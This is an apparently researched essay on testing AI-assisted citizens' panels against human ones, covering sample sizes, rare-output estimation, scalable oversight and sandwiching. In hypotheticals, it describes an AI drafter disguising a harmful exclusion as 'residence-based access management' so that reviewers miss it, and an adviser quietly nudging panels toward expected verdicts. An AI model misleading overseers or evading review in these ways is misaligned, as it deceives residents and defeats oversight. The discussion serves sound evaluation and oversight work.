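According to Flechtner's summary of their 2025 study, Kreia Umbelino and Veri gave surveys from 24 deliberations to 54 individual language models and compared the answers with those of 526 people who had taken part. The average Deliberative Reason Index was 0.34 for people and 0.18 for models, and people scored higher in 19 of the 24 cases. People consistently outperformed 23 of the models, while the other 31 did about as well as people on average. The comparison favoured people because they had already deliberated, while the models had not even seen the transcripts. The results suggest that agents start with a weaker connection between reasons and preferences, but they can't show how much discussion would strengthen it.

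### Panels of people and AI agents

Filling only some of the seats with agents is cheaper than using an all-human panel and less drastic than replacing everybody. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested groups of one person and two AI judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Each group had to decide which of two statements about a scientific development was true. The researchers instructed one AI judge to begin with a correct general belief about the topic and the other with a mistaken one. All three judges read a debate between two other AI systems and then discussed it in turns of up to 50 words.

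Of the 105 people, 53 chose the true statement at first, 57 after reading the debate and 60 after the discussion. This improvement, from 50.5% to 57.1%, was too small to distinguish from chance. The AI judges became more accurate after the debate, then lost most of that gain in the discussion. Accuracy among those with the correct belief rose from 83.7% to 98.8%, then fell to 88.4%. Among those with the mistaken belief, it rose from 22.1% to 32.6%, then fell to 24.4%.

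People did not become less accurate by talking to AI judges. This is mildly reassuring, but the two AI judges started with opposing beliefs, so the person rarely faced a united AI majority. That would change if a city filled seats with copies of one model. Suppose six of the twelve seats on a road-charge panel go to agents that all favour the charge, 60% of residents favour it, and nobody changes their mind. The charge then needs only one supporter among the six residents to win a majority, so the panel adopts it 99.6% of the time, compared with 66.5% for a panel of twelve residents.

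### Whether better simulations would change the results

Real participants in the Shin-Kori poll had expert presentations, question sessions and moderators. The agents had two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each and spoke for two to four sentences at a time. A fuller simulation might well lead to different final results, but it could not correct the starting opinions, because the agents gave those before reading anything. The limited discussion also seems an unlikely cause of too much change, since it moved support by up to 18 points while the real three-day session barely moved it.

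The format of the discussion also matters. In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) asked three older models to assign blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from an online forum. When pairs of models answered at the same time and then saw each other's reasons, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in at most 3.1% of cases and Gemini 2.0 Flash in up to 41%. When the models spoke in turn, both tended to follow earlier speakers. So debates might differ more from sealed monologues if the format were changed.

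Flechtner's panels had only two rounds. The distance between agents grew by only about 0.3 from a starting figure of 6.5, and a longer discussion could reverse this. The survey after the discussion also showed agents their earlier answers. This may have made them less likely to change those answers and made discussion look less effective than it was, since a one-line reminder nearly stopped Jang and colleagues' agents from changing sides.

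Another possible problem is temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. At zero, a model nearly always gives its most probable answer, so one that leans 60–40 towards the road charge could produce twelve supporters out of twelve. Jang and colleagues used zero for their main survey but repeated it at a temperature of 1, and the average gap from the human answers was still 31 points. Flechtner used zero throughout, and outside the persona pilot every agent in a panel had the same instructions, so some of the lack of diversity may come from the set-up. More randomness would spread the answers out but would not necessarily make them match people's answers.

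Jang and colleagues also switched off reasoning, the step in which a model works through a problem before answering. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) reports that reasoning brought models closer to people on a task about probabilities but did not close the gap completely. Reasoning could weaken the sealed-monologue result if it led agents to consider one another's arguments properly, and the experiment would be easy to repeat with reasoning switched on. Reasoning seems less likely to fix the lack of diversity, which Flechtner found in every configuration, including those with reasoning. Kreia Umbelino and Veri also found no consistent advantage for reasoning models.

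General improvements in capability do not seem to have solved this problem. Most of Flechtner's models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But when Jang and colleagues ran their models between August and October 2026, GPT-6-sol was no closer to Korean public opinion than the much older GPT-4.1-mini.

Training agents specifically to represent people is more promising. Low and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Jarrett and colleagues trained language models to lead a group to the same outcome as the person each model represented would have, and showed that the models could approximate this. Such agents would still need the sealed-monologue test, because they might have learned which outcomes are typical without learning to respond to new arguments.

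## How many deliberations it takes to detect rare divergent outcomes

If 2% of reference panels and 4% of AI-assisted panels reach a divergent outcome, an experiment with 100 panels of each kind would produce, on average, two such outcomes among the reference panels and four among the AI-assisted panels. But the AI-assisted panels would have about a 27% chance of producing no more divergent outcomes than the reference panels. Organisers can calculate in advance how many panels they need to make such a misleading result unlikely.

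### Ordinary differences

Suppose first that organisers face an easier task. Half the panels in each arm would adopt the road charge, and the organisers want to show that the adoption rates differ by less than 10 points. They test at the 5% level and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of succeeding if there is no difference.

With n panels in each arm, the standard error of the difference is √(0.5/n). Under the equivalence procedure described earlier, the observed difference has to be at least 1.645 standard errors inside the margin. When the true difference is zero, the observed one falls within 1.282 standard errors of zero 80% of the time. The margin therefore has to equal 1.645 + 1.282 = 2.927 standard errors:

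0.10 = 2.927 × √(0.5/n), so n = 0.5 × (2.927/0.10)² ≈ 430

With twelve members per panel, that is about 5,200 people in each arm. A sample-size calculator from Zarathu uses the same formula. Outcomes vary less when their rate is further from 50%, so fewer observations are needed. An example from UC Davis Health with an 85% success rate and the same margin needs only 219 observations in each group.

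Organisers have to rule out a large difference in both directions, which takes two tests. Penn State's *Sample Size and Power* uses 0.842 instead of 1.282 in its formula, which would reduce the number of panels needed to about 310. With 310 panels, each test fails about 20% of the time when the rates are equal, so the chance of passing both is only about 60%.

Penn State also calls it optimistic to assume no true difference. If AI help raised adoption from 50% to 55%, the difference would still be within the margin, but organisers would need about 1,230 panels in each arm to show that it was.

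### Rare differences

For divergent outcomes, suppose first that organisers only want to find out whether the rates differ. An ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level requires an observed difference of at least 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of seeing one that large, the true difference has to be 0.842 standard errors larger still, or 2.802 in total. With rates of 2% and 4%, this gives

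0.02 = 2.802 × √((0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96)/n), so n = 0.058 × (2.802/0.02)² ≈ 1,140

That is about 13,700 people in each arm. Rare outcomes vary less than common ones, which reduces the number of panels needed, but the difference to detect is also much smaller, and the number needed grows with the inverse square of that difference. Even a one-sided test would need about 900 panels in each arm.

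Detecting a doubling in the rate of divergent outcomes is also easier than establishing the earlier claim that the rate rises by less than one percentage point. The table shows how many panels organisers would need for an 80% chance of establishing each result.

| Result to establish | True rates | Panels per arm | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption rates within 10 points | 50% and 50% | 430 | 5,200 |
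| Adoption rates within 10 points | 50% and 55% | 1,230 | 14,800 |
| Adoption rates within 10 points | 50% and 58% | 7,630 | 91,600 |
| Divergent outcomes differ | 2% and 4% | 1,140 | 13,700 |
| Divergent outcomes up by less than 1 point | 2% and 2% | 2,420 | 29,100 |
| Divergent outcomes up by less than 1 point | 2% and 2.5% | 10,880 | 130,500 |

An AI system that caused one extra divergent outcome in 200 panels, as in the last row, would meet the city's standard, but no city could afford to run enough panels to prove it by counting verdicts.

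### When no panel reaches a divergent outcome

A simpler test is to run AI-assisted panels and hope that none of them reaches a divergent outcome. If the true rate is p and the panels are independent, the chance of seeing none in n panels is (1 − p)ⁿ. Organisers can exclude the rate p with 95% confidence once this chance falls to 5%, which requires

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

This gives 299 panels to exclude a rate above 1%, and 2,995 to exclude one above 0.1%. The rule of three approximates the upper limit as 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who read that an operation has had no complications, or who have not yet had a serious one themselves.

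This test needs no comparison arm, but its standard is absolute, and the reference panels would almost certainly fail it. If their divergence rate is 2%, the chance of seeing no divergent outcome in 299 of them is 0.2%. The test is better suited to a shorter list of extreme outcomes that well-resourced panels hardly ever reach, such as a recommendation that breaks the law.

An AI-assisted process that meets the standard will still often fail this test. If its true rate of divergent outcomes is 0.5%, half the permitted rate, it has a 78% chance of producing at least one in 299 panels. Organisers can decide in advance to allow one divergent outcome, but they then need 473 panels to exclude a rate above 1%. If they decide this after seeing the first failure, the stated confidence level will be wrong.

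A count of zero is also weaker evidence if researchers could have missed divergent outcomes. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm whenever they report none. If the people who code the recommendations notice only 80% of divergent outcomes, 299 panels with none detected exclude a rate above 1.25% rather than 1%, and organisers need 373 such panels to restore the 1% bound.

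### Comparing whole distributions

Organisers who compare full recommendations may have hundreds of categories and no particular one they want to test. Computer scientists call this problem closeness testing, a type of distribution testing. They ask how many samples a test needs, in the worst case, to tell whether two unknown distributions are the same or at least a distance ε apart.

Distances in this field are usually the plain sum of absolute differences, which is twice the total variation distance, so a total variation of 0.10 corresponds to ε = 0.2. With k categories, the number of samples needed for closeness testing grows in proportion to

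max(√k / ε², k^(2/3) / ε^(4/3))

Both terms grow more slowly than k, so with enough categories a test can work even if most of them never appear in the sample. The test counts how often pairs of panels make the same recommendation. If AI-assisted panels match one another more often than they match reference panels, the distributions differ, even if nobody can yet tell which recommendations are responsible.

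Passing such a test is better evidence than an ordinary non-significant result, because the test has a guaranteed chance of rejecting distributions that are ε apart. The guarantee does not cover distributions that are close but not identical. The three invented human teams were between 0.06 and 0.12 apart in total variation, so even another careful human team might fail the test.

Tolerant testing is designed for this situation. The test has to accept distributions that are at most ε₁ apart and reject those at least ε₂ apart. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, worked out the cost almost exactly. Tolerance adds a term that grows roughly in proportion to

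(k / log k) × max(ε₁/ε₂², (ε₁/ε₂²)²)

Their upper and lower bounds differ by at most a factor of log k. When ε₁ is half of ε₂, the number of samples must grow almost as fast as the number of categories. If coders used 10,000 categories instead of 100, this term would be about 50 times larger, and the two closeness terms would be 10 and 22 times larger. The formulas leave out constant factors, so they show how quickly the required number of panels grows but not what that number is.

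A test that accepts close adoption rates needs more panels than one that accepts only identical rates, partly because the largest difference it accepts is nearer to the difference it must detect. Telling a 5-point difference from a 10-point one takes about four times as many panels as telling no difference from a 10-point one.

The other reason applies when there are many categories. Efficient tests add up squared differences between the counts. If the test is for identical distributions, any consistent excess over chance is evidence that they differ. Once small differences are acceptable, the size of the excess is not enough to tell whether the distributions are close enough. Suppose there are 100 equally common recommendations. If AI help raises one of them from 1% to 6% and slightly lowers the rest, the total variation distance is 0.05 and the squared differences add up to 0.0025. If it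 instead raises half of them to 1.2% and lowers the other half to 0.8%, the distance is 0.10, but the squared differences add up to only 0.0004. A test that relied on squared differences would reject the smaller change and accept the larger one. To avoid this, organisers have to learn a good deal about individual categories, which takes more panels.

Requiring reliable verdicts increases the number of deliberations needed. *Replicable Distribution Testing* (2025) considers tests that must usually give the same answer when repeated with fresh samples. In its lower bound on the number of samples for closeness testing, one term doubles and another quadruples each time the permitted chance of disagreement halves.

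If the outcomes are continuous, such as embeddings of full texts, no finite number of samples is enough to compare two arbitrary distributions. *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Closeness Testing for Continuous Distributions* (2025) describes the usual solutions, which are to assume the distributions have a particular shape or to group the outcomes first. Grouping is easier to defend here, because nobody knows what shape a distribution of recommendations should have.

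None of these bounds solves the problem of rare outcomes, which have little effect on the total distance unless organisers weight outcomes by cost.

### Outcomes nobody listed

A panel might also recommend something no coder had thought of. Good–Turing estimation gives a rough idea of how likely this is. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed it while trying to break the Enigma cipher, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022).

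The estimated chance that the next deliberation produces a new outcome is the number of outcomes seen exactly once, divided by the number of deliberations observed. If six recommendations appear only once across 200 AI-assisted panels, the estimated chance that the next panel produces a new one is 6/200, or 3%. Each of the six was new when it appeared and has not come up again, so their share of the panels indicates how often new recommendations are still appearing.

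The estimate can be far off with so few panels. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's worst-case average squared error at about 0.61/n for n panels. With 200 panels, this is a typical error of 5.5 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate itself, although the error is smaller for most distributions.

The estimate is particularly weak for very rare outcomes. If one panel in 10,000 proposed something disastrous and the rest chose among four common recommendations, a sample of 200 panels would probably contain no outcome that appeared exactly once, so the estimate would be zero. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that no estimator can be accurate in relative terms for every possible distribution.

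The 3% also covers every kind of new outcome, good or bad. A panel that exempts hearses has produced a new recommendation but not a divergent one. The figure depends on the coding, since coders who treat every exemption as a separate category will record more outcomes that occur only once. It is most useful for comparing arms coded by the same people. If the figure were 8% for reference panels and 3% for AI-assisted ones, AI help might be narrowing the range of ideas, even if the four main verdicts had not changed.

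### Panels that are not independent

All these calculations assume that each panel provides new information. If organisers spread their panels over several questions, panels that consider the same question will tend to reach similar outcomes. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between questions. With m panels on each question, organisers have to divide the total number of panels by the design effect:

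1 + (m − 1)ρ

Ten panels on each of 40 questions make 400 panels. If ρ is 0.11, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.11 = 1.99, and the 400 panels provide about as much information as 200 independent ones.

| Questions | Panels on each | Total panels | Equivalent independent panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 400 |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 201 |
| 8 | 50 | 400 | 63 |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 336 |

The last row shows that more panels on the same questions can add only a little information. With 40 questions, any number of panels is equivalent to at most 40/0.11, or about 364, independent panels. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* likewise advises that the number of clusters (here, questions) usually matters more than their size.

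The correlation ρ would be about 0.11 if, for example, 84% of questions never produced divergent outcomes and the other 16% produced them one time in eight, for an average rate of 2%. In educational research, most intraclass correlations are between 0 and 0.20, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*. But those figures describe students in the same classes, and nobody seems to have measured the correlation for divergent outcomes of deliberation. A pilot with several panels on each of many questions would provide a first estimate.

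Organisers can recover some of the loss by giving both arms the same questions and comparing the arms on each question. A question that is difficult for everyone then affects both arms equally. The remaining loss comes only from variation between questions in the effect of AI help.

Ignoring the correlation can make results look far too precise. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing language models, cites 2024 work in which standard errors more than tripled after researchers accounted for repeated answers to the same question. Tripling the standard error has the same effect as losing eight ninths of the sample.

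### When panels share a model

The outcomes of AI-assisted panels can also be correlated because the panels use the same AI system. Suppose the overall rate of divergent outcomes is 1%, but they all come from one month in a hundred, when a faulty update makes every panel diverge. If organisers run 299 panels in a single month, there is a 99% chance that they see no divergent outcome. If the panels were independent, that chance would be 5%. Running 3,000 panels in the same month would still leave it at 99%.

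Using several models is less of a safeguard than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

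The overlap was even greater on questions about Colombian law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

Forecasts have a similar problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. By the design-effect formula, three models with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent models, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1 independent people.

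Unlike the question of road charges, these tasks had right answers, so the correlations may differ for advice to a panel. Panel members can also reject bad advice. But organisers should not count panels with three different AI advisers as three independent tests of AI advice. They should also spread their panels over several months and model versions, and report the number of versions alongside the number of panels.

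### Learning more from fewer panels

Few organisers can afford thousands of panels, so they may want to make divergent outcomes more common in the test than in practice, most easily by choosing questions that provoke them. If reference panels diverged 10% of the time on such questions and AI-assisted panels 20%, organisers would need only about 200 panels in each arm to detect the doubling, instead of 1,140.

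This assumes that AI help has a similar effect on ordinary questions. A system might double the rate of divergent outcomes on questions about who may enter the city but have no effect on questions about parking. Organisers also have to think of the right provocations. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, warn that a deliberate search can find failures too rare to matter and miss real ones by looking in the wrong place.

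**Importance sampling** deals with the first of these problems by correcting for the provocation. Suppose 5% of panels would ordinarily come across a newspaper story that blames suburban drivers for a fatal accident. Organisers give the story to half of 200 panels. Each panel with the story then gets a weight of 0.05/0.50 = 0.1, and each panel without it gets 0.95/0.50 = 1.9. If 30 panels with the story diverge and one without it does, the estimated ordinary rate is

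(30 × 0.1 + 1 × 1.9) / 200 = 2.45%

The correction is only as accurate as the 5% figure. If 10% of panels would really have seen the story, the same results would imply a rate of 3.9%. Every situation that could lead to a divergent outcome must also have some chance of appearing in the test, because weighting cannot correct for situations that never appear.

Language models suit this method well because researchers can often calculate exactly how likely a model is to produce a given text. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) at ARC tested it on very small models. They estimated how often random input would make a model produce a particular word or word fragment, where the true probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They limited their methods to about 65,000 model runs and checked the estimates against more than four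 billion random runs.

Importance sampling was more accurate than fitting a distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolating its tail, and both were better than random sampling. But importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the rare output, which can be impossible even when the probability is easy to calculate another way. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the failures people worry about involve long texts and actions, not single words.

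Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to full answers in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Such estimates are needed because a single answer to each request can miss rare harmful ones. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 dangerous requests when researchers took only its most probable response. When they drew 10,000 responses to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

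A city could use this method to estimate how often an AI drafter proposes barring suburban residents, but not how often panels accept the proposal, because nobody can calculate how likely a resident is to say a particular sentence.

**Branching** divides a rare outcome into more common steps. Suppose organisers run 100 panels, and ten of them write a draft that treats suburban residents differently. They save those ten transcripts and run ten new continuations from each. If 20 of the 100 continuations end by barring suburban residents, the estimated rate is 0.10 × 0.20 = 2%. Organisers would have 20 divergent outcomes to examine, compared with about four from 200 complete panels. The advantage over running complete panels is larger for rarer outcomes, such as one that requires three successive steps, each with a one-in-ten chance, and so occurs only 0.1% of the time.

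Statisticians call this multilevel splitting. It assumes that divergent outcomes develop through steps that organisers can recognise, and that a restarted discussion continues as the original would have. AI agents meet the second condition fairly well, but residents can't restart a discussion, and new members who read the transcript have not spent a day arguing with one another. The continuations also share only ten starting points, so they provide less information than 100 independent panels would.

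Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied splitting to the internal activity of the same kind of small models that Wu and Hilton had used. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting was more accurate than the strongest rival method on two of the three models and about level on the other. When underestimates counted much more, the rival could do better because it tended to overestimate. Organisers who fear divergent outcomes more than false alarms might reasonably prefer a method that tends to overestimate.

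**Extrapolation** can estimate the risk of a rare outcome without observing it. Jones and colleagues estimated, for each question, the probability p that a model would give a harmful answer. They converted p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and found that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of questions above a given score fell roughly linearly as the score rose. Extending this line predicts the risk from the worst question in a much larger set.

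For example, suppose one question in ten has at least a 1% chance of a divergent outcome, and one in a hundred has at least a 5% chance. The scores for these two probabilities are −1.53 and −1.10, a rise of 0.43 for a tenfold increase in rarity. Adding another 0.43 gives −0.67, which converts back to a 14% chance for the worst question in a thousand. Adding 0.43 again gives a 28% chance for the worst in ten thousand.

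When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. They did not study what happens if the questions in deployment differ in kind from those in the test.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, point out that these forecasts assume that the straight line continues beyond the observed scores and that the test includes the kinds of input that cause the worst failures. They tried the method on real prompts marked as toxic, using the probability that a response began with an offensive word, and the forecasts were too low for all eleven models. They propose training the model so that its worst failures fit the forecast, which reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial tasks.

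Extrapolation has a more basic difficulty for human panels, because organisers would need hundreds of panels on a single question to distinguish a 1% risk of divergence from a 3% risk. They could instead use a score that every panel provides, such as the share of members who vote for an unacceptable option. That would assume that panels that nearly diverge are a good guide to panels that do, which organisers would have to check on questions where divergence is common.

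### Reviewing outcomes before anyone acts on them

A city could also have people check every AI-assisted recommendation against a fixed list of unacceptable ones, such as excluding residents by neighbourhood. If 4% of panels make a recommendation on the list and reviewers catch 90% of these, only 0.4% of panels would make an unacceptable recommendation that reviewers miss.

Reviewers are much easier to test than panels, because organisers can plant unacceptable recommendations among the real ones. If reviewers catch all 36 planted recommendations, the city can be 97.5% confident that they miss no more than 10% of such recommendations. If four of 100 AI-assisted panels reach a listed outcome, the city can be equally confident that the true rate is no more than 9.9%. Multiplying the two limits gives 0.99%, so the city can be at least 95% confident that fewer than 1% of panels would reach a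 listed outcome that reviewers miss. Without review, the city would have needed 299 panels with no listed outcomes to show the same thing.

The planted recommendations must be as hard to spot as real ones, and reviewers must not know which ones are planted. An AI drafter might describe the exclusion of suburban residents as "residence-based access management", and reviewers who practised on blunter examples could miss it. If every panel uses the same drafter, reviewers might miss it in every panel.

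Review also changes the city's claim from "AI-assisted panels rarely reach divergent outcomes" to "few of the listed divergent outcomes survive both deliberation and review." This may be enough for a city that can discard a bad recommendation. It is less useful to a developer who wants to learn what people would conclude after deliberating, because the reviewers' list already determines part of the answer.

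The list cannot catch outcomes that nobody anticipated, and it does not restore the missing rejections. Discarding recommendations also changes the other rates slightly. If reviewers removed every divergent outcome from the AI-assisted panels, adoption would rise from 58% to 60.4% of the remaining outcomes, which is more than 10 points above the reference rate of 50%. Applying the same list to the reference panels would raise their rate to 51.0% and bring the difference back within the margin. Both arms should therefore go through the same review.

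## Extending the result to new questions and new models

A city can compare AI-assisted panels with reference panels only on questions that reference panels can handle, such as a road charge. AI help would matter most on questions that reference panels can't handle, because people would have no other good way to answer them. Suppose AI-assisted panels had passed every test on local transport. The city might then ask them to plan flood defences for the next hundred years, with more technical evidence than any panel could read. It would be assuming that the test results also hold for untested questions and for whichever AI model it is using by then.

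### Testing non-experts against experts

AI researchers face the same difficulty when they supervise a system whose work they can't fully check, a problem they call scalable oversight. Ajeya Cotra proposed studying it while people who know the answers are still available. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) developed the proposal, known as sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than most people but less capable than experts. Non-experts use the model to do the task as reliably as they can, without help from experts. Once the non-experts are satisfied, experts judge the results. The aim is to find a method that works consistently enough for people to trust it without experts.

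The three-arm experiment on the road charge already resembles a sandwiching experiment, with ordinary panels as the non-experts and reference panels as the experts. Sandwiching adds the useful rule that organisers must finish adjusting the AI system, and say whether they trust it, before they see any reference verdicts.

Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version in which multiple-choice questions with known answers replaced experts. For each task, they analysed the answers four people gave to 100 questions with the model's help and 100 without it.

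| Who answered | Specialised exam questions | Questions on a long story, in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90% | 94% |

The participants learned the correct answer after each question, but nobody could tell them the answer to a question that the experts couldn't answer either. Help also made people more confident. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, slightly more than their accuracy did.

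Later studies have been less encouraging. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the exam data and found that people were less likely to be right when they had exchanged more than one message with the model. The researchers suspect that participants succeeded partly by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. In their own experiment, 192 people used an older model to answer questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people using it 71%. In a second experiment, participants spent about 20 minutes researching each question online and became more confident in the model's answers even when those answers were wrong.

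*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that people were right and GPT-5-mini wrong on only 8.9% of questions. On the questions where the model was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain came mostly on questions the model had got right, and accuracy did not improve significantly on those it had got wrong.

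AI-assisted panels could therefore match reference panels on the road charge because the advice was good, even if members would rarely notice bad advice. Failing to notice bad advice matters little on the tested questions but a great deal on harder ones. Organisers could measure how often members detect errors by planting some. For example, the adviser in some panels might say that exemptions would cost the city $2 million a year when the true figure is $20 million. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) bases its guarantees on two similar rates, which are how often a check passes a false claim and how often a person carries out the check incorrectly.

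Sandwiching also stops working when the experts no longer know more than the people they are judging. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and often brought it near or above that of experts. On such tasks, researchers need another way to find out who is right.

### Extrapolating from easier questions

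Organisers could instead test a series of increasingly difficult questions and see whether the outcomes of AI-assisted panels diverge from those of the reference panels. One measure of difficulty is how long human panels must deliberate before their outcomes settle, which is three days for the road charge.

Suppose organisers find questions that need one, three, nine and 27 days, and the gaps in adoption rates between AI-assisted and reference panels are 2, 4, 6 and 8 percentage points. Extending this trend by two more threefold steps predicts a gap of 12 points on a 243-day question, which no city could test. If each measured gap has a standard error of 3 points, the 95% interval for the prediction runs from about 2 to 22 points, even if the trend stays linear. To achieve that standard error, organisers would need about 560 panels of each kind for each question length, including 560 that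 meet for 27 days.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* proposes similar extrapolation for AI systems that do research. Ideally, developers would plot how well a system behaves against the task's length, the difficulty of checking it, and the quality of supervision in training, though Redwood expects the real evidence to be messier. Redwood is not very worried about length, since a developer could run a test a fifth as long as the real task and extrapolate only fivefold. It is more worried about conceptual work that would take people years to check, because a longer test does not make the results easier to judge.

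The trend may not hold for harder questions or more capable advisers. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) suggests that debate between AI systems may help human judges above some threshold of ability and mislead those below it. If panels have a similar threshold, the gap could stay small as questions get harder, then grow suddenly once members can no longer follow the arguments. A more capable adviser could have the same effect even if the questions got no harder. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments in which overseers succeeded less often in each of four oversight games as the system they oversaw grew stronger.

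A trend could also reflect how familiar the model is with each question. Cities have argued about road charges for decades, so a model's training data probably includes the best arguments on every side. The data may contain nothing useful about a new question, even one that a panel could settle quickly. Organisers should therefore include some questions that became contentious only after the model's training ended.

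Some alignment researchers would replace one long extrapolation with many short ones. In one version, an AI system that imitates an expert working for three months helps create and check one that imitates six months of work, and so on. Critics reply that errors may compound, and that some thinking can't be divided among workers who each have only a short time. If each step independently had a 95% chance of being sound, all five steps in a five-step chain would be sound only 77% of the time.

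### The same outcome by another route

Even a perfect match in outcomes would not satisfy people who think a decision's legitimacy depends on how it is reached. According to Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude*, someone who follows AI advice on a moral question receives a conclusion instead of reasoning towards one, which changes "who is doing the deciding." A resident who has to pay the road charge might accept it if neighbours had argued it through, but object if they had approved a chatbot's draft.

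People may also be owed reasons. An essay on a BMJ blog considers a patient who is refused chemotherapy and told only that the algorithm is rarely wrong. Many people would find this answer inadequate even if it were true. Lang, in a commentary on medical AI, summarises the opposing view that reliability matters more ethically than transparency. Cosmos Institute sets out a stronger case for deference, in which people might be obliged to follow an AI that reliably outperformed human deliberation on the measures that matter morally. For example, people respond more to one identifiable victim than to thousands of statistical ones, and an AI system might not.

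Outcomes are the natural standard for a safety argument. Judging whether an AI system with goals drawn from assisted deliberation would do something terrible requires knowing what those goals are, and a fair procedure would not be reassuring if it produced terrible goals. A government has to meet standards for both outcomes and procedure, because residents can reasonably reject a harmless policy if they weren't properly consulted about it.

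But how an AI system reaches its outcomes also matters to anyone who cares only about the outcomes, because it affects whether they will keep matching those of human panels. Suppose two AI systems both produce the reference distribution on the road charge. One helps members find and weigh evidence, while the other has learned what citizens' panels usually decide and nudges members towards it. A new study then shows that the charge would push traffic past three primary schools. Panels using the first system may change their verdicts, while panels using the second may not. Organisers could test this by giving both kinds of panel surprising but true evidence and comparing how much their verdicts change.

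### When a difference is an improvement

A difference from the reference panels may mean the AI system corrected a human mistake. AI-assisted panels reject the road charge 8% of the time, compared with 18% for reference panels. Perhaps the reference panels that rejected the charge believed night-shift workers would have no way to get home, and the AI system found a bus timetable that showed otherwise.

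Organisers can give each fresh panel two recommendations, one from an AI-assisted panel to adopt the charge and one from a reference panel to reject it, with the reasons and evidence for each. The organisers rewrite both in the same style, put them in random order and do not reveal which panel each came from. The fresh panel chooses one and explains why.

A majority for the AI-assisted side would not by itself show an improvement. Of the reference panels that either adopted the charge outright or rejected it, 74% adopted it, so fresh panels would probably favour adoption whoever had written the reasons. Organisers therefore also need pairs in which both recommendations come from reference panels. If fresh panels prefer adoption 74% of the time in these pairs and 75% of the time in pairs with an AI-assisted recommendation, the AI system's reasons have had almost no effect. If the second figure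 is 92%, the AI-assisted panels had more convincing reasons, and the explanations should show which ones persuaded the fresh panels.

The organisers can then check the decisive reason. If it is the bus timetable, they can check whether the buses still run and, if they do, give the timetable to new reference panels. A fall in rejections from 18% to about 8% would be good evidence that the AI system had supplied a missing fact. If the buses stopped running last year, the AI-assisted panels were misled.

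Some experiments support showing people both sides. Recchia and colleagues found no overall benefit from giving people the model's arguments for both answers, but an exploratory analysis found that it made them more accurate when the model was wrong. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, reading a debate between two AI systems raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas consulting a single AI adviser did not improve it. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a cooperative alternative to debate, in which two AI advisers try to resolve their disagreement before a weaker AI judge decides. This protocol beat debate in 10 of 12 conditions, though human judges might respond differently.

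Organisers should also give fresh panels the timetable itself, as well as the AI system's account of it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found that people checking facts relied too heavily on an AI assistant that displayed its verdict, confidence and explanation. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence.

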